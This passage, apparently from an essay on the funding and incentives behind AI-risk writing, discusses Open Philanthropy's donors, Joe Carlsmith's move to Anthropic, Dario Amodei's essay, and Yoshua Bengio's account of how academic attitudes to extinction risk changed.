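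After the 2024 election, critics said that Open Philanthropy's main donors wouldn't support right-of-centre work on AI policy, and that applicants could lose a grant by criticising Moskovitz in public. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team conceded that the donors had ruled out some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but said that other funders had millions of dollars available for such work and that good applicants were scarcer than money. He also circulated a list of staff and grantees who had publicly criticised AI companies, and later removed two journalists because his organisation had never funded their publication. The list shows that grantees feel free to criticise the companies, but it doesn't address the complaint about criticising Moskovitz.

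Money may become less scarce. EA Funds, which is replacing its long-term grant programme with one for transformative AI, expects much more philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it. Competition among funders for good writers would make those writers less dependent on any one funder, but if all the funders share the same fear, a grantee who stopped believing in the danger would still have no one else to fund their work.

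Carlsmith is the only author in the table to have worked for both a foundation and an AI company. He discusses how each move might affect his judgment in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Open Philanthropy gave him about seven years to work out what he thought about AI, with more freedom than a university would have allowed, and also supported his independent writing. At Anthropic he works on Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company's AI should behave. He needs approval to publish anything about that work but can otherwise write freely in his own name. He admits that informal pressure, lack of time and his shares could still affect what he says.

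Carlsmith takes some comfort from having published his main views before he joined. The experiments on timing suggest that this gives real but partial protection. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would accept shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe. Carlsmith says in the post itself that he will arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave and to see the shares fall. He also expected to be more worried than most of his new colleagues about AI escaping human control, and his signature on the July 2026 letter suggests that he was still willing to speak publicly after eight months at the company.

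Amodei's position is stranger because he both warns about AI and sells it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay's remedies deserved more attention than its warnings. Quartz described the essay as delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital", and noted its thesis that the prize is too attractive for anyone in the race to slow down. It is the longest essay on the subject by the head of an AI company. A foundation could not easily have bought it, and investors in AI paid for Amodei's time.

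### The academic standing of risk talk

Until about 2023, a computer scientist who talked about extinction could expect colleagues to laugh. In a talk titled *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says that he had read books about the danger and talked to people who feared it, but didn't take it seriously until ChatGPT appeared and he began to think about his children's future. No new argument had changed his mind. The arguments had been available for years, and Bengio, a leading expert, had set them aside without writing a rebuttal, as many others presumably had.

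The two open letters of 2023 made the subject respectable but provoked a backlash. That June, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Researchers who study bias, surveillance and labour complained that extinction was taking all the attention. Bengio reports that people asked him to stop talking about catastrophe for this reason, which he compares to asking someone to stop talking about climate change because it might distract from child labour. The pressure he describes came from academics and campaigners who mostly distrust AI companies, so industry money is a poor explanation for it.

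In July 2024, Bengio wrote that people no longer systematically ridiculed extreme risks, though he still thought governments weren't taking them seriously enough. He was then leading an international scientific report on AI safety with more than 70 experts and a panel of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. *Philosophical Studies* commissioned a special issue on AI safety, with the director of the Center for AI Safety as one of its guest editors. Philanthropy can change what counts as academic work in this way, because a philosopher who writes for such an issue gains a publication that helps her career, whichever side she takes.

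As the risk case gains standing, academics may therefore write more rebuttals as well as more warnings. They get no credit for refuting an idea that colleagues consider silly, but may get some for refuting one that governments discuss. All five rebuttals in the table date from 2023 or later, at least two years after Carlsmith's report, although the arrival of ChatGPT would explain that just as well. The change has limits, since few researchers in the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. A young researcher who wants to please her department still has safer subjects than existential risk, whichever side she would take.
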